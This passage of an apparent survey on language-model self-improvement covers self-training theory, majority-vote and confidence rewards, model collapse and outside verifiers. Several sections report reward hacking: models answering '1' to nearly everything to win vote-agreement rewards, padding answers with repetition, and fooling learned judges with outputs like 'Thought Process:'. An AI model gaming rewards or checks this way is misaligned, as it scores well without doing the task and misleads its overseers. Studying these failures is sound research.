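Image classifiers show learning across examples more clearly. Suppose a classifier labels ten out of 100 cat photographs as dogs. A student model trains on these pseudo-labels, with a rule that neighbouring photographs should get the same label. Two photographs are neighbours if small changes, such as cropping, can make them nearly identical. If the ten mislabelled photographs have 50 correctly labelled neighbours, the student can keep the ten mistakes and follow the rule only by labelling those 50 as dogs too. Labelling the ten as cats fits the pseudo-labels better, because it contradicts ten of them instead of 50.

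Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, prove a general version of this result. Their expansion condition requires every sufficiently small set of examples from a class to have a neighbourhood at least c times as large as the set itself, with c above 3. In the cat example, the ten mislabelled photographs and their 50 neighbours make 60, so c is 6 for that set. The original classifier must also be wrong on less than a third of each class, and small changes must rarely turn an example of one class into an example of another. If they do so for at most a share μ of examples, the error rate of the best-fitting student is at most

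2/(c − 1) × (pseudo-label error rate) + 2c/(c − 1) × μ.

With c = 6, μ = 0 and a pseudo-label error rate of 10%, the student's error rate is at most 4%. If μ is 0.5%, the limit rises to 5.2%.

The argument fails when the mistakes are isolated from correct examples. If all ten mislabelled photographs show hairless cats and have only each other as neighbours, the student can label them all as dogs without breaking the rule. Like the popular wrong answer in the voting example, these errors have nothing nearby to contradict them.

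None of this violates the data-processing inequality, because the student has information that the original classifier's labels don't contain. The unlabelled photographs show which examples are close together, and the engineers supplied the rule that small changes shouldn't affect the label. New questions might help a language model in a similar way if the same method can solve many of them, although the theorem doesn't cover that case.

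### Learning longer sums from shorter ones

In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to solve problems harder than any in its labelled data by training on its own answers. They mostly used a small language model with 14 million parameters, trained from scratch on millions of easy problems with correct answers. In each later round, the model answered 50,000 slightly harder problems, such as sums with one more digit, then trained on those answers along with all the earlier data.

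| Task | Hardest labelled problems | Filter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition with digits reversed | 16 digits | None | Near-perfect up to 100 digits |
| Copying a string | 10 digits | None | Perfect beyond 120 digits |
| Ordinary addition | 10 digits | Length | Over 98% up to 70 digits |
| Multiplication with written steps | 5 by 5 digits | Length and agreement | Near-perfect up to 9 by 9 digits |
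| Shortest path through a maze | 9 steps | Agreement | Successful up to 30 steps |

Writing numbers backwards makes addition easier for a model because it can add the units first and carry as it goes. Addition in this format and copying needed no filter. On the other three tasks, errors in the model's answers built up over the rounds until the unfiltered loop failed.

The filters did not use the correct answers. Lee and colleagues noticed that wrong answers to harder problems were often too short because the model had dropped digits or skipped steps. The length filter therefore removed answers much shorter than the longest in the batch. The agreement filter compared answers from models trained from different random starting points. When multiplying a five-digit number by a six-digit number, the models averaged 31% accuracy, but 93.3% of the answers that at least four of the five models agreed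 on were correct. In mazes, filtering by agreement worked about as well as using a program that checked every move and the final position.

This looks like a new ability. A model trained only on ten-digit sums would almost certainly get 70-digit sums right too rarely for sampling and voting to help. In the loop, however, the model needed good coverage only of problems slightly harder than those it had already learned, and training on these gave it good coverage of the next level.

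The result is consistent with the data-processing inequality because the labelled short sums already contained the information needed to work out the rules of addition. The model learned to apply those rules reliably to longer numbers. The researchers gave it a lot of help by supplying the problems, increasing their difficulty in small steps, and choosing a length filter that suited the typical errors. With a faster schedule, the model learned ten-by-ten-digit multiplication in 19 rounds instead of 41, but that schedule used accuracy on test problems to decide what to practise next. Few real subjects have an exact scale of difficulty, or one procedure that works at every level.

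### A strict closed loop on logic puzzles

In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) gave a model only unlabelled puzzles and made it supply every answer and judgment itself. The puzzles concern knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. If Ann says "Bob and I are both knaves", she can't be a knight, because her statement would then be false. She must be a knave, and since her statement is false, Bob is a knight. The test puzzles had two to eight people, and an answer counted as right only if it identified everyone correctly.

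In the basic version, the model wrote eight answers to each training puzzle and judged each answer 16 times. If at least 60% of the judgments agreed, the researchers labeled the answer right or wrong to match. They discarded the other answers and used preference training on pairs of answers, one labeled right and one labeled wrong. For oracle supervision, they replaced the model's judgments with the true labels. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 with four billion parameters.

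| Training | All puzzles | Puzzles with 6–8 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 10.3% |
| Closed loop, one round | 40.7% | 17.5% |
| Closed loop, with criticism and revision | 42.2% | 17.1% |
| Closed loop, three rounds | 44.1% | 19.7% |
| Closed loop, small puzzles then larger ones | 44.8% | 20.6% |
| Oracle supervision, one round | 46.6% | 21.4% |
| Oracle supervision, small puzzles then larger ones | 53.3% | 28.2% |

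Training used puzzles with two or three people, and the rows with larger puzzles added a second stage with four or five. The best closed loop achieved 62% of the gain from oracle supervision on the same sequence of puzzles. The researchers tried several cutoffs for the judgments and reported test results for each, so choosing the best row slightly favours the closed loop.

The 12-billion-parameter model improved from 47.5% to 52.8% with criticism and revision, compared with 53.6% for oracle supervision. The oracle-supervised version had only one round and no revision, so the comparison is uneven. With oracle supervision, the smaller model gained another 6.7 points when it trained on larger puzzles after small ones, and the larger model might have gained too.

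The smaller model improved even though it was a poor judge at first. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, it accepted 26 of the right ones and 21 of the wrong ones. If these accepted and rejected answers were paired at random, the right answer would be the accepted one in about 60% of the pairs that had one right and one wrong answer. This signal is weak, but random errors can largely cancel out over many pairs. After one round of training, the model accepted 31 of the right answers and only nine of the wrong ones, so its judgment had improved too.

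Other models gained less. The one-billion-parameter version improved only from 7.8% to 8.4%. Random guessing would score about 7%, so the model had little ability to build on. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 17.3% to 19.4%, while oracle supervision raised it to 30.6%. When the four-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on 20,000 general reasoning questions instead, it gained 1.6 points on MATH-500 and lost 0.2 on GSM8K. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model couldn't reliably recognise flawed reasoning in open-ended answers.

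They conclude that the loop mainly made the model more likely to give answers it could already produce. Over three rounds, the Gemma model's accuracy with one answer per puzzle rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, but the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 32 attempts barely changed, from 78.0% to 78.8%. The 32-attempt result is weaker evidence than it seems, because lucky guesses could hide changes in the model's real ability. A puzzle with three people has only eight possible answers, so 32 random guesses would almost always include the right one. Across all the puzzle sizes tested, random guessing would solve about 60% of puzzles within 32 attempts.

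Guessing helps much less on MATH-500, where three rounds of training on the general questions raised single-answer accuracy from 75.8% to 78.3% and success within 32 attempts from 93.8% to 94.0%. This also suggests that training made existing abilities easier to use rather than adding new ones, although with success within 32 attempts already at 93.8%, new abilities would have been hard to detect.

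## Why training on one's own judgments levels off or collapses

Qi and colleagues' closed loop on logic puzzles raised accuracy by 9.7 points in its first round, but by only 3.4 points over the next two. Other loops have stopped improving, and some have then lost all their gains. A model can run out of judgments it can still learn from, become more confident in its mistakes, or start giving less varied answers. All of these problems can occur in one training run, but they have different causes and remedies.

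### When the gap closes

*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes the slowdown with two equations. Solver uncertainty, S, is the average of −log p for an answer drawn at random from the model, where p is the probability the model gives to that answer. It is zero if the model always gives the same answer. Verifier uncertainty, V, is the same measure for an answer chosen from several samples. The model scores each sample, and the software discards those with low scores and keeps the remaining answer with the highest probability for its length.

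Training on the chosen answers lowers both quantities. In the simplest case, each falls in proportion to the gap between them:

dS/dt = −α(S − V)

dV/dt = −β(S − V)

Suppose S starts at 1.0 and V at 0.8, with α = 1 and β = 0.5. V then falls half as fast as S. By the time S has fallen by 0.4, V has fallen by 0.2, so both are at 0.6 and nothing drives them any lower. The general formula for the limit is

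(α × V at the start − β × S at the start)/(α − β).

If β is 0, the verifier never improves, and the solver can only reach the verifier's starting level of 0.8. If β is 0.75, the limit is 0.2.

Sun and colleagues trained several small models for ten rounds and fitted curves of this kind to the results. For Phi-4-mini, the curves explained more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty in all four settings. The model's accuracy on the training questions rose from 30.3% to 45.1% in competition mathematics and from 73.4% to 88.5% on GSM8K. The good fit is weak evidence for the proposed mechanism, because a curve with an adjustable height, speed and limit will fit almost any process that gradually slows down. Song and colleagues provide better evidence, having found that the generation-verification gap nearly vanished within two or three rounds.

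The ceiling in this model comes from the assumption that α is greater than β. If the two were equal, the gap would stay at 0.2 and both uncertainties would keep falling at a constant rate. If β were greater, the gap would widen and improvement would accelerate. The gap narrowed in Sun and colleagues' experiments, which supports the assumption for the models they tested. But the equations don't explain why a verifier must improve more slowly than a solver.

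The equations also have implausible consequences. With β = 0.5, a solver whose uncertainty starts at 1.0 ends at 0.6, but one that starts at 1.2 ends at 0.4, so the solver that starts out worse ends up better. With β = 0.9, the limit is −1, although uncertainty can't be negative.

A more serious weakness is that low uncertainty doesn't mean an answer is right. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has an uncertainty of zero. Because the procedure favours answers the model already finds likely, uncertainty could fall without any improvement in accuracy.

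### When agreement replaces correctness

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority votes, much as Zuo and colleagues did, but on larger sets of problems. At best, this roughly doubled the model's accuracy on new competition problems. With two of the three training sets, the gain was about as large as from training on true labels.

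The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy rose just as quickly at first and peaked after 400 to 600 updates, at about three-quarters of the level that training with true labels eventually reached. It then collapsed, while the model trained with true labels kept improving. Accuracy also collapsed on one of the easier sets when training continued beyond two passes through the data.

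As accuracy collapsed, the reward jumped. The model was writing almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. Repeating one answer was easier to learn than solving hard problems, and it earned the maximum reward because samples that all give the same answer always agree with the majority. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring highly without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

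*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports a similar collapse in a small Qwen3 model, which came to answer "1" to almost everything. Its average reward rose from 1.35 to 2.00 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, which is about the share of problems whose answer was 1.

### Why questions affect each other

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves that training on votes drives the probability of a question's first majority answer towards 100%. Each complete update multiplies the odds of that answer by e^(1/β), where β here controls how strongly training holds the model near its previous version. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, 83% and then 93% over three updates.

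If training rewards a wrong answer, the right one soon becomes too rare to help. When the right answer has a 1% chance of appearing in each sample, there is a 72% chance that none of 32 samples will contain it, and even a perfect verifier would then have nothing to reward. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes its title from this kind of failure.

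The theorem explains how a model becomes more confident in a wrong answer, but not how it comes to answer "1" to every question. It assumes that each question's majority answer never changes, and "1" can't have been the initial majority answer to most of the questions. One answer can take over only if training on one question changes the answers to others. This can happen because the model uses the same weights for every question, so an update that makes "1" more likely on one question can make it slightly more likely on others.

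*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) analyses this influence in a simplified model of training. Below a threshold number of problems, training only sharpens the answers to each one, but above it, every problem ends up with the same answer. Near the threshold, runs with identical settings can have either outcome, depending on which answers happen to be sampled. Models that start out confident enough never collapse.

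He et al. found a similar threshold in real training. With 32 or 128 problems, a small Qwen3 model stayed stable for 600 updates, but with 512 or more it always began reward hacking. This helps explain why training on votes works well on small tests such as AIME, which has 30 problems. Shafayat et al. suggest that the model soon settles on one answer to each problem. All its samples then earn the same reward, which leaves no difference to learn from.

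In another experiment, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. Training on those answers still improved its scores on two other sets of competition problems. The improvement can't have come from correct answers, because after 100 updates none of the majority answers was right. The model may have learned to finish its solutions properly, or to use its existing knowledge more consistently. Early gains from training on a model's own judgments are therefore poor evidence that those judgments are accurate.

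### Rewards for confidence

A simpler method rewards a model directly for being confident. He et al. compared four rewards of this kind with majority voting, using the same small Qwen3 model on DAPO. Performance rose and then fell with all five, though at different speeds and in different ways.

One reward was the probability of the whole answer. If a model gives each token a probability of 90%, a ten-token answer has a probability of 35% and a 100-token answer about 0.003%, so the model learned to write very short answers. Two other rewards averaged the model's certainty over all the tokens. Repeated text is easy to predict, so the model padded its answers with repetition. Performance declined more slowly with voting and with self-certainty, a reward that favours next-token probabilities that are far from evenly spread.

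He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. Training corrected the model's answer on two problems and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one on a third. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already preferred.

They conclude that such rewards only amplify what a model already prefers, but one of their results suggests that this is too simple. After training on votes for the 30 AIME problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 68.1% of single answers right, while the original model scored 50.8% even with a majority vote over 1,024 answers. As in Zuo and colleagues' earlier results, useful habits probably spread between problems through shared weights, which can also spread a bad answer.

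### Harder questions and worse labels

The loops described so far need a supply of questions. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, had the model write its own. They made two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes mathematics problems and a Solver that answers them. For each problem, the Solver gives ten answers, and p is the share that match the most common one. The Challenger's reward, before a penalty for repetitive questions, is

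1 − 2|p − ½|.

It is highest when half the answers agree. The Solver then trains on problems where three to seven of the ten answers agree, with the majority answer as the pseudo-label.

Three rounds of training on its own pseudo-labels raised a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average mathematics score by 6.5 points, to 49.1%. In the fourth round, the score fell to 46.5%. The pseudo-labels had been getting less accurate from the start. Judged against GPT-4o's answers, 79% were right in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. In a separate check, Gemini judged 71% to be right in the first round and 42% in the fourth.

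The design probably causes part of this decline. It rewards the Challenger for writing problems on which the Solver's answers disagree, and a majority vote is less reliable on those problems. As the Challenger gets better at writing them, it produces worse training data. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in VisPlay, a similar system for questions about images, where the estimated accuracy of the pseudo-labels fell from 72% to 61% over three rounds.

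Wrong labels can't be the only cause of the collapse. The smallest R-Zero model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began to decline when 71% of its labels were right, while the four-billion-parameter model was still improving when only 49% were. Huang and colleagues suggest that models also lose variety or amplify their own biases. When a single model played both roles, its labels were less accurate in every round and its scores fell after the first round.

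It is unclear whether larger models remain stable longer during this training. They did in R-Zero, but in He and colleagues' experiments a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters stayed stable longer than one with four billion. The two studies used different methods and tested only a few sizes, none above eight billion parameters, so neither is a good guide to much larger models.

Some systems have run for longer without declining. *MM-Zero* (2026) reports that a model for text and images, trained without any outside data, was still improving after five rounds. This result doesn't show whether the model would have levelled off with more rounds.

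### Losing variety

Training on generated data can do damage even when every example is correct. Suppose a model writes about 100 topics equally often. Researchers draw 100 texts from it and train a new model on them, which reproduces the topics in exactly the sample's proportions. They then draw 100 texts from the new model and train another the same way, and so on.

Any given topic has a 37% chance of being absent from the first sample. The new model never writes about an absent topic, so the topic can't return. On average, about 63 topics survive the first round, 47 survive the second and 16 survive the tenth. Rare topics are the most likely to disappear. A topic that makes up 0.1% of a model's output has a 90% chance of disappearing in a single round.

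Shumailov and colleagues made this problem widely known as model collapse in work from 2023 and 2024. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that training can avoid collapse by keeping the real data and adding the generated data to it. In the example, suppose the 100 original texts stay in the training set and each round adds 100 new ones. After ten rounds, the set has 1,100 texts. A topic can become rare, but every topic still appears in at least one text because the originals are still there.

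This is a convincing reply to the claim that generated data must ruin future models, since developers have no reason to throw away their real data. But if a model finds a new way to solve a problem and uses it in only a few of its answers, that method can still disappear in the next round of training, because the real data don't contain it.

Training on selected answers can also reduce the variety of a model's answers, because it favours some kinds over others. True labels prevented this in Song and colleagues' experiments, but they don't always. *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can reinforce wrong lines of reasoning even when an outside check supplies the rewards. The resulting confident errors crowd out other attempts. Penalising these errors more heavily made a large set of samples more likely to include a right answer, without making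 single answers less accurate.

Variety in the questions matters too. When Huang and colleagues removed R-Zero's penalty for repetitive questions, the average mathematics score after training fell from 49.1% to 45.8%.

### Removing noise and forgetting the signal

Losing information can help at first, if most of what a model loses is noise. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, work this out exactly for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. The first model learns from noisy labels. Each later model trains from scratch on new examples, labeled only with the previous model's predictions.

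Each model has more features than training examples, so it learns only part of what the previous model learned. The noise is spread over many directions, and each round loses a large share of it. The true signal lasts longer if it lies in a direction where the examples vary a lot, because each new set then captures most of it.

After t rounds of self-training, the error from forgetting the signal is

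r²s(1 − (s/(s + τ))^(t+1))².

Here r measures the strength of the signal, s is how much more the examples vary in the signal's direction than in others, and τ is the number of features divided by the number of examples, minus 1. The error from noise shrinks by a factor of 1 + τ each round, apart from a small error added by using new examples.

The table gives the average squared error when there are twice as many features as examples (so τ = 1), s = 25, r = 1, and the noise in the first labels has a variance of 4.

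| Rounds of self-training | Error from forgetting | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 4.04 | 4.07 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 2.05 | 2.19 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 1.06 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 0.18 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 3.07 | 0.04 | 3.11 |
| No end | 25.00 | 0.00 | 25.00 |

Three rounds of self-training cut the error by almost three-quarters, without any new labels. After that, the models lose signal faster than they lose noise. If self-training continues indefinitely, the model ends up predicting zero for everything, for an error of 25. Wu and colleagues also show how to estimate the best stopping point from the data.

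The initial improvement depends on the signal being easier to preserve than the noise. A language model's consistent mistakes are more like signal in this respect, so repeated training would tend to keep them. The calculation is also a rough guide to language models because they usually continue training from their previous weights and select among their answers. In the regression itself, the forgetting stops if there are at least as many examples as features, because each new model then copies the previous one exactly. The copy includes the noise, so the model doesn't improve either.

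### What the remedies achieve

Developers don't need labels to detect a collapse into one repeated answer, because unrelated questions start to receive the same answer. They can also remove the incentive to collapse. Shafayat and colleagues did this by taking majority votes from the original model once and using them as pseudo-labels throughout training. A model that always answered "1" would then earn a reward only on questions whose stored answer was 1. Training became much more stable, and the model performed about as well as it had at its peak with constantly updated votes. *Don't Peek at the Answer* reduced the problem by preventing the reward from directly reinforcing the tokens of the final answer.

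Choosing easier questions also helped. Shafayat and colleagues trained on the third of DAPO's problems where the model's answers agreed most often, which they could identify without labels. Reward hacking did not appear in three passes through the data, and accuracy reached about the same level as training on all of DAPO with true labels. Votes are more reliable on easier problems. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* found that the share of wrong majority answers rises sharply with difficulty. However, the model gets no training on the hardest problems, where it has the most left to learn.

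Other changes to training have only delayed the decline. In He and colleagues' experiments, sampling 32 answers per question led to collapse within 180 updates, while sampling eight kept training stable for a full pass through the data. More samples make the vote more reliable, but they also train the model more strongly towards the winning answer. Even with the most stable settings the team found, training collapsed after about 1,000 updates. Stopping training early avoids the decline, and Shafayat and colleagues found a good stopping point with true labels for only 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems.

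A closed loop may last longer when checking is much easier than solving. He and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. The model judged its own solutions by checking the arithmetic and the rules. After about 200 updates, its judgments became less accurate as it learned to exploit its own checking, but they later recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. For a version already trained to follow instructions, that share rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. The base version succeeded with only one of two wordings of the checking instructions, so the loop still depended on how well the model could check.

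None of these remedies corrects a mistake a model makes consistently and also accepts when it checks. Stored votes preserve the mistake, and easier questions only make it less common. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that replacing wrong pseudo-labels with true ones on a well-chosen set of questions substantially reduced collapse. But the researchers used the true answers to find those questions. A developer without the answers would also have to pay for labels on many questions the model had already got right.

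## What outside checks add

An outside checker that only answers yes or no can expose even the mistakes that a model always accepts. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, trained a neural network to compute eigenvalues, numbers that characterise a matrix. Its first choice was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate it rated most likely was that accurate for only 19.2%. A checker that accepted accurate candidates and rejected the rest would have tripled the network's accuracy.

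### Why a yes or no is informative

The data-processing inequality, which limits what a model can learn from its own outputs, gains a term when verdicts V come from outside. For anything Z computed from the model M and the verdicts,

I(W; Z) ≤ I(W; M) + I(W; V | M),

where W is again the facts about the world. The last term measures what the verdicts reveal beyond what the model already contains.

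Suppose a model assigns equal probability to 100 answers, exactly one of which is right. Identifying the right one takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits of information. A checker that rejects wrong answers one at a time supplies that information after about 50 checks on average, without producing an answer itself. If the model instead assigns a well-calibrated 99% probability to one answer, a perfect check of that answer adds only about 0.08 bits on average.

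Some outside checks help by doing computation more reliably than the model does. For example, a proof checker determines whether a proof is valid. The model could in principle do this itself, because validity depends only on the proof and the rules of logic, but it doesn't do it reliably.

*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) counts fresh human data, feedback from an environment and a fixed, independent verifier as outside signals. In one of its experiments, a judge had to infer the marking criteria from each conversation instead of receiving them. Its criticisms looked reasonable in every round, but the quality of the results collapsed. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) compared loops that tried to recover a hidden mechanism from data. Loops with independent checks reached about 99% accuracy,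 about 45 points higher than closed self-training. The closed loop's outputs remained consistent with one another even after it stopped improving, so a consistency check would not have detected the problem.

Verdicts on a model's answers can only select among the answers it produces. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in a simplified model of reinforcement learning, an answer with zero probability stays at zero. A teacher that supplies solutions can get past this limit. Of the problems that a model had rarely or never solved in *Phantom Gains* (2026), an outside teacher brought 8 to 11 within reach in each run, while self-training brought at most two.

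### Games and programs that settle the answer

DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, given the rules and starting with random moves. For each position, a neural network gives a probability for every legal move and predicts the result, v. A search then explores likely continuations and produces better move probabilities than the network's. When the game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training moves the network's probabilities towards those of the search and reduces (z − v)².

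Training the network to imitate the search resembles sharpening, since the network learns from a more thorough version of its own judgment. The result z comes from outside the network. If the network rates a position at 0.9 and then loses (z = −1), the squared error is 3.61. The same network plays both sides, so both players have the same blind spots, but these can't make the recorded result false. In 100 games against Stockfish, then a leading chess program, AlphaZero won 28 and drew the rest.

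*Absolute Zero* (2025) applies the idea to programming. A language model writes a short program and an input. Software runs the program, discards it if it crashes or gives inconsistent results, and otherwise records the output. The model then practises predicting the output, finding an input that produces a given output, or reconstructing the program from examples. Software checks each attempt by running code. The model also earns a reward for writing problems it solves only some of the time.

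R-Zero's majority-vote labels became less accurate as its problems became harder. *Absolute Zero* avoids that decline by checking answers with a computer, which runs a program correctly no matter how hard the model finds it. But running a program doesn't show whether the problem was worth practising.

### Ranking checks by reliability

Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked the signals that models can use to improve themselves, with proof checkers at the top and a model's own confidence at the bottom.

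| Check | What its approval establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms, provided that the checker works correctly | Whether the statement means what people intended |
| Running code and tests | The program gave the required results on the inputs tried | Errors on other inputs, and requirements that nobody tested |
| Learned judge | The answer has features that the judge associates with good work | Errors that the judge shares with the model, and answers that exploit its weaknesses |
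| The model's own confidence | The model finds the answer likely | Confident mistakes |

They find that demonstrated self-improvement tracks this order, but call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. Subject matter may explain part of the pattern, because proof checkers and tests are mostly available in mathematics and programming, where progress is also easiest to measure.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, shows that error rates vary widely within each type of check. On MATH-500, software that compared final answers with an answer key rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as a judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Another learned judge erred mostly in the other direction, rejecting 39.2% of right answers and accepting only 2% of wrong ones.

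Training can also exploit weaknesses in learned judges. Some judges approve a response consisting of a single colon. When researchers trained a model against a judge that was easily swayed by stock openings, 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Human marks can make a judge more reliable, as in DeepSeekMath-V2, but they don't guarantee that it will handle unfamiliar outputs well.

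A different model can still be a better judge than the one in training. *CARE* (2026) describes a customer-service system in which an external model diagnoses the in-house model's failures, because the developers expect that a model would reinforce its own errors if it diagnosed itself. A person approves each new version.

### What checked search has found

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program. An evaluator runs and scores each version, and the software includes the best versions in later prompts. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. It also improved data-centre scheduling and the low-level code that multiplies matrices on AI chips. By 2026, according to Chen and colleagues, engineers had applied the same method to the layout of code across large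 data centres and to software for computing on encrypted data.

In AlphaEvolve, the evaluator measures whether a program works and how well. The language models generate the ideas, but their weights don't change during the search, so only the collection of programs improves. Faster software for AI chips found this way can still help developers train later models.

Proof checkers have supported larger discoveries. In November 2026, L. Alpöge released a machine-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The proof consists of 175,187 files in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks every deduction. Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, compiled the whole archive in 52 hours without an error. The final theorem uses the standard definition from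 Lean's mathematical library, and the proof depends only on that library's three usual axioms.

A critic named Nielsen had objected that one geometric condition in the proof is defined as "True", so it has no geometric content. Schiller confirmed this but disagreed that it makes the proof empty. A valid proof that 5 = 2 + 3 stays valid if someone adds a meaningless condition to one of its steps. The conclusion has to follow from the axioms, but the intermediate steps don't have to mean anything interesting.

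The model wrote the proof, and the kernel checked the deductions in it. The check doesn't show which mathematical ideas make the proof work. It also didn't improve the model, which would require training a model on the result.

### Passing a check without solving the problem

#### Tests

Tests cover only some of what a program should do. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for models to repair. On 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an automated attacker found a repair that was known to be wrong but passed the tests.

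Incomplete tests don't always ruin training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), wrong programs that passed such tests kept earning rewards but did not become more common. Almost half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs.

An agent can also improve on one set of tests without becoming better in general. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) took agents that four automatic methods had improved on one benchmark and tested them on another. The modified agents' average scores were higher than the original agent's in only 7 of 16 comparisons.

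#### Formal statements

A proof checker can't detect whether a problem was translated correctly. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers gives 0, and so does dividing 2 by 0, so a statement that looks right can mean something else. If a statement's assumptions contradict each other, anything follows from them and the proof is trivial. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on five sets of Lean problems and their variants. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with a mechanical proof of the defect. Many of the others may be false alarms or repeats of the same problem in different versions.

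The software around the kernel can fail too. A bug in older versions of Lean allowed one command to report success for proofs that the kernel had not properly checked, and at least three published proofs by an AI system relied on it. Valid proofs can also leave a project's main result unproved. *ProofVMM* (2026) audited a project in which the kernel had accepted 21 supporting theorems, but the main target remained open because none of them was a step toward proving it.

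The Riemann hypothesis is a favourable case because its statement takes a few lines and uses definitions that mathematicians had already examined. People can therefore check the translation even though the proof is far too long to read.

#### Answer keys

Labels can be wrong as well. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from physicists. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and other tools, got 49 right. At first it seemed to have failed several more, but the physicists rechecked their own solutions and found subtle errors. Training against the original answer key would have withheld reward for those correct answers.

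The model's disagreement with the answer key exposed those errors. Other tests have this problem too. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts who re-marked leading physics benchmarks found broken evaluations.

#### A development score that stopped being useful

In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run the later training of a 30-billion-parameter model for a public reasoning competition. In each round, eight agents tried different training data and settings. They could measure progress with an internal development score and the competition's leaderboard.

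| Round | Development score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In the third round, the agents found ways to do much better on the development set's equation puzzles, but the leaderboard score hardly moved. The system then changed its instructions for the fourth round, telling agents to accept a lower development score if the leaderboard score rose. It finished at 0.87, just behind the best human entry.

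Shi and colleagues see this as evidence that an automated loop can detect when its own measure has become misleading. The system revised its strategy without human help, but people had written the rules that made the leaderboard authoritative and had told the system to watch the gap between the scores. Without the leaderboard, the third round would have looked like the system's greatest success. The finding comes from a single campaign that nobody has repeated.

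### How much outside signal is enough

No one has established how little outside information a loop needs, as Chen and colleagues point out. Theory gives thresholds for simple cases. Suppose a generator labels a share p of yes/no examples wrongly, and a filter keeps a share φ of the right labels and ψ of the wrong ones. Right labels outnumber wrong ones in the filtered data if (1 − p)φ > pψ, which is the same as

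p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ).

Feng and colleagues prove that, in their model, a student trained on unlimited filtered data becomes perfectly accurate if the filter keeps more right labels than wrong ones, and gets everything wrong if it keeps more wrong ones. A filter that keeps 80% of right labels and 40% of wrong ones therefore works as long as fewer than two-thirds of the generator's labels are wrong.

With their eigenvalue network, filtering could be less strict than the formula requires. They trained new networks on its answers, using a filter that kept every accurate answer and some of the inaccurate ones. With ten million examples, a new network beat the original as long as the filter let through no more than about 54% of the inaccurate answers. The formula would have set the limit at 25% for a generator that is wrong 80% of the time. Errors in eigenvalues can go in many directions and may partly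 cancel out, whereas wrong yes/no labels all err in the same direction. A perfect filter nearly doubled accuracy, but with no filter the new network did worse than the original, despite having 50 times as many training examples.

A stronger model doesn't necessarily make a better filter. In one experiment, a model was trained on selected news summaries written by Llama-2. Selecting the summaries to which Llama-3 assigned the highest probability worked no better than selecting at random, although Llama-3 was the better summariser. Selecting by Llama-2's own probabilities did improve the newly trained model, perhaps because those summaries were easier to learn from.

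#### Random errors and exploitable ones

Repeated training can succeed with a weaker signal than a single round needs. According to Rad and colleagues, the direction of learning depends on

J = (share of right answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted).

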